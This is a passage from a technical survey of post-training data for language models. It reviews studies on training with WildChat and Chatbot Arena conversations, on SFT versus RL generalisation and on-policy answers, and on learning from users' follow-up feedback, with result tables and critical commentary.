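A strict filter for well-written prompts can evidently remove useful examples. This is a risk when cleaning up real conversations, where people often write carelessly. But the gain from UltraMix may be somewhat overstated, because Djuhera and colleagues used benchmark results to decide what to add and then measured the improvement on the same benchmarks.

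The study also can't show what real prompts contribute. Tülu 3's preference data mixes WildChat with many other sources, and none of the 14 benchmarks tests open-ended chat, where WildChat made the largest difference in the supervised fine-tuning experiments.

### Training on Chatbot Arena data

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce an influential public ranking. Developers whose models take part also receive many of the prompts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on this data gives developers an advantage. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that enters its models in the ranking.

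The Chatbot Arena experiment compared three fine-tuning runs of the same 7B Cohere base model. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, multilingual, maths and coding data. Each run lasted about 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or roughly 166,000 examples. Unlike the Tülu 3 experiment, this one kept the amount of training constant, so each Arena example replaced one from Cohere's collection.

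The test was ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Chatbot Arena users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Share of Arena data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. With 500 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 2 points, so sampling error cannot explain the first gain of 19 points. The 7-point gain between 30% and 70% is less certain, because the team trained each model only once.

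Some of the advantage could come from repeated questions. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message conversations that Cohere received from Chatbot Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the prompts sent in December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. If a similar share of ArenaHard's prompts had near-copies in the training data, and the model won all of those comparisons, repetition would account for at most 9 of the 26 points gained. Most of the improvement would have to come from learning the kinds of question Arena users ask and the kinds of answer the judge prefers.

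Over longer periods, the prompts change. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share in Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. The share in Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese ranking, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. Last month's prompts are therefore good preparation for next month's, and better preparation than prompts from two years ago. ArenaHard contains only English prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the trained models would have handled this shift.

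### Whether the Arena gains generalise

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena and "do not translate to broader generalization". They base this on MMLU scores, which did not improve.

MMLU is a poor test of this claim. It consists of multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, and a model can become much better at explaining, planning or writing without learning any new facts. The imitation research in the previous section likewise found that conversational data improved people's ratings of a model but not its knowledge. A flat MMLU score shows that the Arena data did not add knowledge, but it does not measure whether the model also got better at answering open-ended questions from people who had never used Chatbot Arena.

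The MMLU scores also give only weak evidence that Arena data damaged the model's knowledge. The score fell by 2.1 points at 30% but recovered most of that loss at 70%, whereas if the data were harmful, the model with the most of it should have done worst. Variation between training runs is one possible explanation, and repeated runs would be needed to rule it out.

LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is "not representative of Chatbot Arena", because it is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model rather than by human voters. On this view, the experiment doesn't establish a gain on the live ranking. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's human rankings. But a correlation among models trained in the usual ways may not hold for one trained specifically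 on Arena prompts. Such a model could score higher with GPT-4o as the judge without becoming correspondingly more popular with voters.

The operators' objection limits the result but does not refute it. They say the paper claims a 112% gain in Chatbot Arena, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the gain in its abstract as one on ArenaHard, "a test set from the arena distribution". Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since the paper comes from a competitor in the Arena and the objection comes from its host.

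Another commentary, *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, argues that training on Arena data is unfair only if some developers have much more of it, and recommends releasing all of it. Because visitors keep asking new questions, a high rank still means that the site's users like the model, even if it was trained on Arena data. Whether other people will like it depends on how much they resemble those users. Singh and colleagues give reasons to expect differences. The site attracts many developers and puzzle enthusiasts, and it limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents. A released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

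### Why the conclusions sound opposed

The two experiments had similar results. In both, real conversations produced a large relative gain on a chat test judged by a model, from 7.5 to 12.4 with WildChat and from 23.5% to 49.9% with the largest share of Arena data. MMLU barely changed, rising by 1.1 points in the first experiment and falling by 0.6 in the second. Lambert and colleagues took their ablation as evidence that diverse real-world data is important, while Singh and colleagues took theirs as evidence of overfitting.

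The two teams disagree partly because they had different aims. The Tülu 3 team was building a general assistant, so a better chat score was one of its goals. Singh and colleagues were asking whether a ranking measures a model's overall quality, so they grew suspicious of the ranking when they saw a large gain on one test and none on another.

Tülu 3 included WildChat in addition to its maths, coding and knowledge data, whereas the Arena examples replaced data of that kind, so any decline in the Arena experiment could be due to the loss of that data. The tests differed too. ArenaHard's prompts came from the same website as the Arena training data, while AlpacaEval's came from elsewhere. The results from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are therefore some evidence that training on one group's conversations helps with other people's open-ended prompts, which is the kind of generalisation that Singh and colleagues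 doubted.

WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, could have served as a third test. Zhao and colleagues had already set aside 14,743 WildChat conversations for it. Similar gains on WildBench and ArenaHard would have suggested that the Arena-trained models had learned something general about open-ended requests from the Arena data. A gain on ArenaHard alone would have supported the charge of overfitting.

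## Whose answers to train on: the model's own or a stronger model's

When the Tülu 3 team removed WildChat from its training data, it removed both the users' prompts and GPT-4's answers to them. To find out what the answers contribute, researchers can keep the prompts fixed and compare answers from a stronger model with answers from the model in training. Researchers call data on-policy when the responses come from the model in training or a close copy of it.

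In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts (on-policy), whereas SFT usually trains it on answers from another source. Much of the evidence on whose answers to use therefore comes from the debate over whether, and why, RL generalises better than SFT.

### The claim that SFT memorises

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on two tasks, then tested it on the same tasks with different rules. In a card game, the model had to reach 24 by arithmetic, using each of four cards once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed instructions through city streets, choosing between compass directions such as "north" in training and relative directions such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

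The table gives success rates under the changed rules, in percent. The rate is the share of games solved for the card game and the share of correct individual steps for navigation.

| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

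RL improved all four scores, though only slightly in the card game, while SFT lowered all four. The model needed an initial round of SFT before RL so that it would produce answers in a stable format. Each model trained under a single rule, so nothing in the data showed that the rule could change.

### Varied instructions and worked reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the SFT models had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never varied in training. They tested this with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4.

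After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of familiar Sokoban puzzles but none of those with renamed moves. It solved 93% in a "fake" test that gave the new instructions but accepted only the old names. The model could still play the game, but it kept using the old names.

Lin and colleagues tried two changes to the training data. They varied the instructions by giving the moves random names in each example, and they added worked reasoning before the answers. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's success rates on Sokoban, in percent.

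| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| With varied instructions | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| With worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| With both | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| RL | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Varied instructions fixed the problem with renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles, whereas worked reasoning did. The card game gave a similar result. On the rule that Chu and colleagues tested, varied instructions raised Qwen's score only from 6% to 7%, while worked reasoning raised it to 86%. That rule introduces numbers above 10, so it changes the arithmetic as well as the instructions.

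SFT with both changes beat RL on almost every test, but the comparison has weaknesses. RL was a weak baseline for Llama 3.1 8B on Sokoban, where it reached only 43% on familiar puzzles. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on these same tests. They took the worked reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model they had trained with RL on each task, so their SFT recipe still relied on RL for its data.

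The failure with fixed instructions could also affect production-like data. Logs from a single product may contain the same system prompt and tool list thousands of times, and a model trained on them could learn to ignore both. Nobody in this dispute has tested this, but the remedy would again be to vary the parts of the prompt that the model needs to read.

### Training on maths and testing on other subjects

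Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, kept the prompts fixed and varied the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 maths problems and tested it on five maths benchmarks and twelve others in areas such as science, planning, Chinese exams and flight booking. RL raised the maths average from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other twelve from 33.8 to 43.8.

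For SFT, the researchers collected one correct answer to each problem, allowing up to 128 attempts. One dataset had 15,607 answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and another had 14,512 from the RL-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers are close to on-policy. The researchers also mixed the two datasets in five proportions. The last column of the table leaves out two of the twelve general tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+.

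| Training | Maths | Twelve general tests | Ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 50.9 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, RL-tuned model's answers | 51.3 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RL-tuned and 30% Qwen3-14B | 51.9 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, half from each | 51.1 | 35.4 | 41.9 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 50.3 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

Models trained on each of the datasets did about equally well at maths. On the twelve general tests, training on the RL-tuned model's answers gave better results than training on the stronger model's. The 70/30 mixture was the best of the datasets, but it still scored 3.7 points below RL.

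That lead comes almost entirely from MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, two related multiple-choice tests. Without them, the 70/30 mixture is within 0.2 points of RL, and the advantage of training on the RL-tuned model's answers over Qwen3-14B's shrinks from 3.8 points to 1.5. On MMLU-Pro, RL scored 45.7, the 70/30 mixture 21.3 and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers 1.1. Guessing among ten options would score about 10, so a score near 1 suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form. Much of the apparent difference in reasoning may therefore be due to answer format.

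The ranking of the mixtures is also uncertain, because Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. On the Chinese exams, the half-and-half mixture scored 28.2, while a mixture with more of Qwen3-14B's answers scored 52.9. Such a large difference is hard to attribute to the proportions alone.

### Matching the amount of data

RL had used far more data than SFT. It generated eight responses to each problem, about 139,000 in total, while SFT used only one. Hou and colleagues therefore built SFT datasets that matched RL in different ways:

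- **Solved problems, about 10,000 examples.** This set had one correct answer for each problem that the model solved at least once during RL. It gave better general scores than the original 15,000 examples, perhaps because it left out problems beyond the model's reach.
- **Correct responses, about 39,000 examples.** For each problem, this set had as many correct answers as RL had produced. General performance came close to RL's.
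- **All responses, about 138,000 examples.** This set added about 98,000 answers with wrong results. General performance now matched RL's.

Wrong answers may help because their intermediate steps are often right. Qwen3-32B judged the steps to be right or mostly right in 91% of a sample of wrong answers, and a second model put the figure at 82%. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones made little difference: the general average was 43.4 instead of 43.7. Extra computation does not explain the gain from the larger dataset, because repeating a smaller dataset for a similar number of training steps gave worse results.

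At the largest size, SFT on the RL-tuned model's answers averaged 43.7 on the general tests, compared with 43.8 for RL. A mixture with 10% of its answers from Qwen3-14B reached 44.4. Hou and colleagues present this as SFT generalising better than RL, but the 0.6-point lead is about one standard error, which doesn't include variation between training runs. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half and led RL by only 0.1 points. The evidence supports a tie between SFT and RL and doesn't identify a best proportion for the mixture.

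Training only on answers from Qwen3-14B did worse than RL in both experiments, by 7.1 and 2.8 points. If the problem with MMLU-Pro persisted in the larger dataset, it could account for much of the 7.1-point gap.

SFT matched RL only when the answers came from a model already trained with RL. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on the gains from RL, but not that developers can skip RL. Developers who already have an RL-tuned model could still use its answers to train other copies of the same base model.

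### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think more answers per problem help because they include more ways of solving it. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each answer, which produced a list of 138, including completing the square and the pigeonhole principle. A few methods were very common and most were rare. The RL-tuned model's dataset covered 101 methods with one answer per problem and 132 with eight.

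To test whether the rare methods mattered, they trained a model on answers that used only the more common ones. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods 455 times instead of 550, and 40 of those responses were correct instead of 108. Training on rare methods evidently affects how well a model uses them, but these counts don't show how much the rare methods contributed to the gain in average scores.

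The paper also proves a theorem about a much simpler model, with one attention layer and one training step. Each question has K correct answers, each reached by a different method, and the test requires a particular method. RL learns all K methods equally and succeeds whichever one the test requires. SFT succeeds on methods that make up at least 1/log K of the training answers to a question, but is right at most half the time on those that make up 1/K or less. For example, with 100 methods, these thresholds would be about 22% and 1%.

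The theorem explains how SFT could fail on rare methods, but it matches the experiment only loosely. Its condition concerns a method's share of the answers, and collecting eight times as many answers from the same model doesn't change the expected shares. Coverage rises with dataset size partly because Hou and colleagues count a method as covered once it appears 100 times. In the theorem, RL also optimises the total probability of all correct answers directly, whereas in practice a model has to find those answers by trial and error.

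### Leaving out the hardest examples

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, offer a different explanation, based on how a common RL algorithm called GRPO uses its data. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, here eight, and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

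Training makes response k more likely if A_k is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of the eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, A_k is about +1.7 for each correct response and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every A_k is zero and the prompt contributes almost nothing to training. RL therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, while SFT trains on all of them.

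Lu and colleagues tested this with models that take both images and text. They sorted training examples by whether the model got all, some or none of eight attempts right, and ran SFT on equal numbers of each kind. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name objects in ordinary photographs, then tested whether it could recognise them in paintings and other artistic images.

| Training examples | Ordinary photographs | Artistic images |
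|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% |
| Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% |
| Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% |

Hard examples improved accuracy on ordinary photographs as much as medium ones did, but lowered accuracy on artistic images by 14 points. The hard examples made up only 13.5% of the full dataset, but they changed the model's parameters more than other examples did.

Averaged over four out-of-distribution tests, SFT on all the data scored 57.6%, RL 59.5%, and SFT without the hard examples 61.1%. (Lu and colleagues report 62.1% for the last figure, but their four scores average 61.1%.) Filtering lowered the score on ordinary photographs by about two points. In these experiments, the team trained only a small set of added parameters. When they trained all the parameters of a 3B model, RL beat SFT on medium examples by 50.6% to 45.0% on artistic images.

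Lin, Hou and Lu and their colleagues agree that SFT's poor generalisation depends heavily on its data, but they differ on what the data should contain. Lu and colleagues remove difficult examples, while Hou and colleagues value rare methods and even failed attempts. These recommendations are compatible, because a rare method can solve a problem that the model finds manageable. Hou and colleagues also got better results when they dropped problems that the model never solved during RL.

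An example may do harm when its response is far from what the model would write, whether or not the response is correct. This could explain both findings. In Lu and colleagues' hard examples, the model never produced the correct answer in eight attempts, so SFT was pushing it towards responses it would rarely give. The wrong answers that worked best for Hou and colleagues came from a model closely related to the one being trained.

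### Fifty models answer the same users

Most requests to a chatbot have no correct answer, unlike maths problems and photographs. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) had more than 50 open models respond to the user prompts in WildChat, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six of these models. The prompts were production-like in every case, and only the responses differed.

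| Model that answered | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.0 | 37 | 30 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini (52B) | 25.1 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 34 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.1 | 38 | 33 |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.3 | 29 | 30 |
| Command R+ (104B) | 13.4 | 28 | 32 |

The choice of model to write the training answers changed the score for open-ended chat by a factor of three, but changed knowledge scores by only a few points. Training on the largest model's answers gave the worst results for chat. For instruction-following, answers from the 8B Llama worked about as well as those from the 72B Qwen.

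A stronger model was not always a better teacher. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B nearly tied on AlpacaEval, but the model trained on Qwen's answers scored 16 points higher than the one trained on Llama's. When Feuer and Hegde compared these two teachers on six benchmarks, the better teacher produced the better student on only half of them, no better than chance.

Students picked up their teachers' style. Across 80 answers, Qwen used bold text 741 times and its student 808 times, compared with 406 for Llama and 331 for its student. The judge tended to describe the answers of Qwen's student as comprehensive and detailed. Much of the gain in chat scores may therefore come from a style the judge rates highly, as with the models that imitated ChatGPT.

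Feuer and Hegde also built a training mixture from Qwen's answers to WildChat prompts, multiple-choice questions and synthetic algebra problems. It beat the Tülu 3 SFT mixture on average over nine benchmarks, with about 40% as many examples. Removing WildChat from the Tülu 3 mixture had lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 5 points, while Feuer and Hegde found that changing which model answered the same prompts moved that score by up to 28 points. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the value of real prompts clearly depends on the responses paired with them.

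The evidence on related models is weaker. Qwen2 7B averaged 0.43 over the nine benchmarks after training on answers from its own fine-tuned version, 0.42 with answers from Qwen2.5 72B and 0.39 with answers from Llama 3.1 8B. For the Llama student, the gap between related and unrelated teachers of similar size was only 0.01. Even for Qwen, training on the 72B model's answers gave much better chat scores than training on the 7B model's (36.7 against 27.1).

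Mixing answers from two models gave no benefit. The mixtures scored about the average of their two sources, unlike the best mixtures in the maths experiments. But Feuer and Hegde tested only 50/50 mixtures, and the gains in the maths experiments were uncertain.

### Why a model's own answers may preserve other abilities

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage skills that the task does not use, which researchers call forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3B Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They used the same prompts for SFT and RL, and tried many training settings. When SFT and RL did equally well on the new task, RL had usually caused less forgetting.

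The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on prompts from the new task:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\log \pi_0(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here π_0 is the starting model and π is the fine-tuned one. The divergence is zero if each response has the same probability under both models, and large if the fine-tuned model is unlikely to give responses that the starting model often gave.

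RL tends to keep this divergence small because it can only reinforce responses the model already produces. Suppose any even number is correct, and a model answers "4" 40% of the time, each of four other even numbers 10% of the time, and an odd number the remaining 20%. The smallest change that removes the errors keeps the even numbers in the same proportions, with "4" at 50% and the others at 12.5% each. SFT on a dataset where the answer is always "0" would make the model just as accurate but move it much further.

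Lambert describes the same contrast by where the samples come from. In SFT they come from the training data, so the model has to give some probability to every response in it. RL samples from the model itself, which can then concentrate its probability on the good responses it can already produce.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea in a small network that labelled images of digits, where any odd digit was a correct label for an odd digit and any even digit for an even one. Divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. They then calculated the correct labels that would move the network least, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL itself. These interventions are good evidence that the choice of responses matters more than the algorithm. The evidence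 for language models is mostly correlational, with divergence explaining 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Training a model on its own answers doesn't always protect it from forgetting, however. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports severe forgetting after SFT on answers that the starting model had written. Forgetting was milder when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, or when the answers came from an RL run. The severity seems to depend on whether the answers keep up with the model as it changes.

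A stronger model's answers can be better than a model's own for teaching it something new. Lu and colleagues trained a 7B model on school problems with images, using either its own correct answers or answers from GLM-4.5, a much larger model. It averaged 53.2% on six reasoning benchmarks with its own answers and 53.9% with GLM-4.5's. A model's own correct answers don't cover the problems it never solves, so a stronger model's answers are more useful for teaching new abilities than for preserving old ones.

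A stronger model's answer can also be rewritten in the style of the model in training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, measure how far a response is from that style by adding each token's log-probability to the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. If the model gives 100 words equal probability, each scores zero, but a word with the same 1% probability scores about −4.6 if the model gave another word 99%. The researchers found that a few tokens with strongly negative scores, often in conjunctions and transitional words, account for most of the difference between a model's own responses and other people's.

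The rewriting method combines the original model's predictions with those of a copy that can see the correct answer. The copy's predictions get more weight where it is confident, which keeps the solution correct, and the original model's get more weight elsewhere, which keeps the wording the model's own. Combined with a modified SFT loss, this method generalised better than DPO and similar methods that train on fixed pairs of responses, but that doesn't show that rewriting can replace RL on newly generated responses.

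## Learning from users' follow-up messages

Most of the preference data described so far came from paid labellers or judge models. Conversation logs contain feedback too, because users often react to an answer in their next message. One WildChat user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay replied "i said 2000 + word", which showed both that the answer had failed and how to fix it. If models can learn from such messages, a product's users also supply feedback for training it.

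### How often users give feedback

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort WildChat's user messages into five types. Opening requests made up 27.1%, new requests 40.4%, retries with feedback 26.5%, retries without feedback 4.8% and praise 1.25%. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback. Praise is rare partly because satisfied users often just leave.

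Estimates of how often follow-up messages contain feedback depend on what counts as feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found explicit criticism in 17% of 10,000 follow-up messages and explicit praise in 1%. Jin and colleagues classed about 36% of follow-ups as retries with feedback, but their category includes extensions of a task, such as asking for 20 more ideas and adding "make them creative".

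Automatic labels are also unreliable. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations both by hand and with GPT-4o-mini. The model correctly distinguished praise, criticism and no feedback for only 55% of messages. Other models may do better, but these frequencies are rough estimates.

### Rewritten answers and user profiles

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed two training methods, which they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). In the first, the model revises its answer in light of the user's follow-up, and is then trained to prefer the revision to the original. The training prompt ends before the follow-up, so the model must learn to give the better answer without being told what was wrong.

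The second method also works for requests that received no follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores them using a profile of the user. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. To make the profile, a language model infers up to five preferences, such as a liking for statistics, from the user's past messages.

Both methods train the model with DPO and add the user's profile to the prompt. The first uses pairs fixed in advance, while the second generates new pairs as the model changes.

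The team did not want to train on ChatGPT's answers, so it had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model being trained, write replacements. This creates a mismatch, because the users were responding to ChatGPT's answers. For example, a complaint that an essay is too short might be attached to a Llama essay of the right length.

Jin and colleagues tested the models on the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users, which they had held out. OpenAI's o3 compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original, taking the user's profile into account. The table gives the new answers' win rates and the models' scores on two public benchmarks. The controls used the same requests without the follow-ups or profiles.

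| Training | Held-out WildChat | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers, without follow-ups | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites using follow-ups | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards without profiles | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards using profiles | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Both methods greatly improved on the original model, but so did the controls. On WildChat, follow-ups added 5.7 points over the control and profiles added 3.4. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, follow-ups added only 0.5 and 1.2 points, and profiles changed the scores by less than a point. User feedback therefore helped mainly with WildChat conversations, and most of the improvement on other prompts came from the rest of the training procedure.

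Ten study participants preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama in 73% and 74% of comparisons. This supports the finding that the models improved overall, but does not show how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

Jin and colleagues also tried the rewriting method on maths, using simulated users who pointed to the first wrong step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, including gains on science questions. The simulated users relied on errors marked by human annotators, so their feedback was much more reliable than an ordinary user's.

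### Filtering and user diversity

Quality filtering made a large difference to the rewriting method. With it, Jin and colleagues report gains of 23.4 points on held-out WildChat conversations and 17.7 on the average of the two benchmarks. Without it, the gains were 2.5 and 3.3. (The scores in the table imply a benchmark gain of about 22 points, but the effect of filtering is large either way.)

The filter kept a rewrite only if the reward model scored it at least as high as the original. It also removed pairs whose rejected answer was short or scored very badly, and those with a large gap between the two scores, since these often come from unclear prompts. The team had already excluded people with fewer than three conversations and people with more than 100, whose heavy use often came from automated scripts.

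On the public benchmarks, filtering seems to have mattered far more than the follow-ups. The control that matched the rewriting method but left out the follow-ups gained about 21 points. Reward models like the one in the filter typically learn from annotated preference pairs, so the most successful version of RLHI probably combined production-like feedback with curated feedback.

The number of users mattered as well. Data from 1,268 users gave better results on held-out WildChat conversations than an equal amount from 10 users, and the gap widened with more data. When Peng and colleagues trained reward models on follow-up messages, having ten times as many users similarly improved accuracy at each dataset size. This may be partly because people reuse their own ways of phrasing requests, as Zhu and colleagues found. But people who write enough to fill a dataset may also be unusual in other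 ways, so the comparison with 10 users may not measure the effect of diversity alone.

### Learning from each token

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use follow-ups through a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It compares the probability that a model gives each token of an answer before and after the user's next message is added to its prompt. SDPO does not involve rewriting answers or training a reward model.

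Write p_i for the probability of the answer's i-th token before the message is added and q_i for its probability afterwards, in both cases given the conversation so far and the answer's earlier tokens. The token's advantage is

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It uses the follow-up only to calculate the advantages, so the model learns to answer better without seeing the follow-up.

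In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and asks for only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Once the model has the objection in its prompt, "YES" is still a good answer, but the words after it become less likely. Suppose the probability of a comma after "YES" falls from 80% to 10%. The comma's advantage is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, so training discourages it. A single reward for the whole answer could not separate the correct word from the unwanted words after it.

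If the user's next message is unrelated, it should hardly change the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its previous response. Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the model to write an email and then asks for 27 times 4. The advantages for the email's tokens are close to zero, so the model learns little from the change of subject.

The method works best when the model can infer what a follow-up implies about its answer. It was designed for a model's own answers, but the answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiments below use an approximation that calculates advantages for the logged answers.

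### Filtered and random conversations

WildFeedback is a subset of WildChat conversations selected because they contain signs of feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations and, separately, on the same number drawn at random from WildChat.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
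|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

WildFeedback gave better results than random conversations on all five tests. Training on random conversations slightly improved the AlpacaEval 2 score, but lowered the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts, which cover maths and coding. The differences are small. WildFeedback's lead on AlpacaEval 2 is 1.2 points, about one standard deviation in Ettinger and colleagues' repeated evaluations. Its consistent lead is some evidence that filtering helps, but the effect was much smaller here than in RLHI.

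Results also varied between models. Training on WildFeedback raised Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 46.1 but lowered its score on hard prompts from 9.0 to 7.8. Two Olmo 3 models gained only about a point on AlpacaEval.

As a check, the team also trained Qwen3-4B by plain SFT on WildFeedback's logged answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2, whereas the team's other method had improved AlpacaEval scores using the same conversations. SFT taught the model to reproduce answers from older models, including many that users had criticised. Zhao and colleagues had earlier made a working chatbot by fine-tuning Llama 2 on raw WildChat conversations, but Qwen3-4B was already a much better assistant than Llama 2.

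### When the content of feedback helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether knowing what a user objected to helps more than knowing only that they objected. They took WildChat conversations in which a user had criticised an answer and had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer, either from the original request alone or from both the request and the criticism. As another control, they had GPT-4o-mini answer requests from random conversations. They then trained two 7B models by SFT on 20,000 conversations of each kind.

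MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, each with a follow-up. WildBench's prompts come from real users and are about five times as long on average. GPT-4 graded the answers on both benchmarks, which use different scales.

| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
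| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten using the criticism | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three datasets, the one that used the criticism gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench. When the team repeated the experiment with conversations from LMSYS-Chat, using the criticism again gave lower WildBench scores for both models, but it improved MT-Bench scores only for Vicuna.

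Surprisingly, real feedback helped with researchers' questions but not with real users' questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that users state what they want more clearly in WildBench's requests. Training on the criticism rewards a model for guessing unstated wishes, which may make it follow explicit instructions less closely.

Much feedback expresses a preference that other users may not share. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the original request with the vegan recipe could learn to add a restriction that most people don't want. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, used Qwen3-8B to divide real follow-ups into separate points. Qwen3-8B classed only 19% of these points as requirements for any good answer, 43% as optional preferences and 38% as unusable. They trained a model's default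 answers only on the requirements, and used a separate component to decide when an optional change was appropriate. For a 14B Ministral model, training the default answers on both requirements and preferences, rather than requirements alone, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 66.4 to 64.6.

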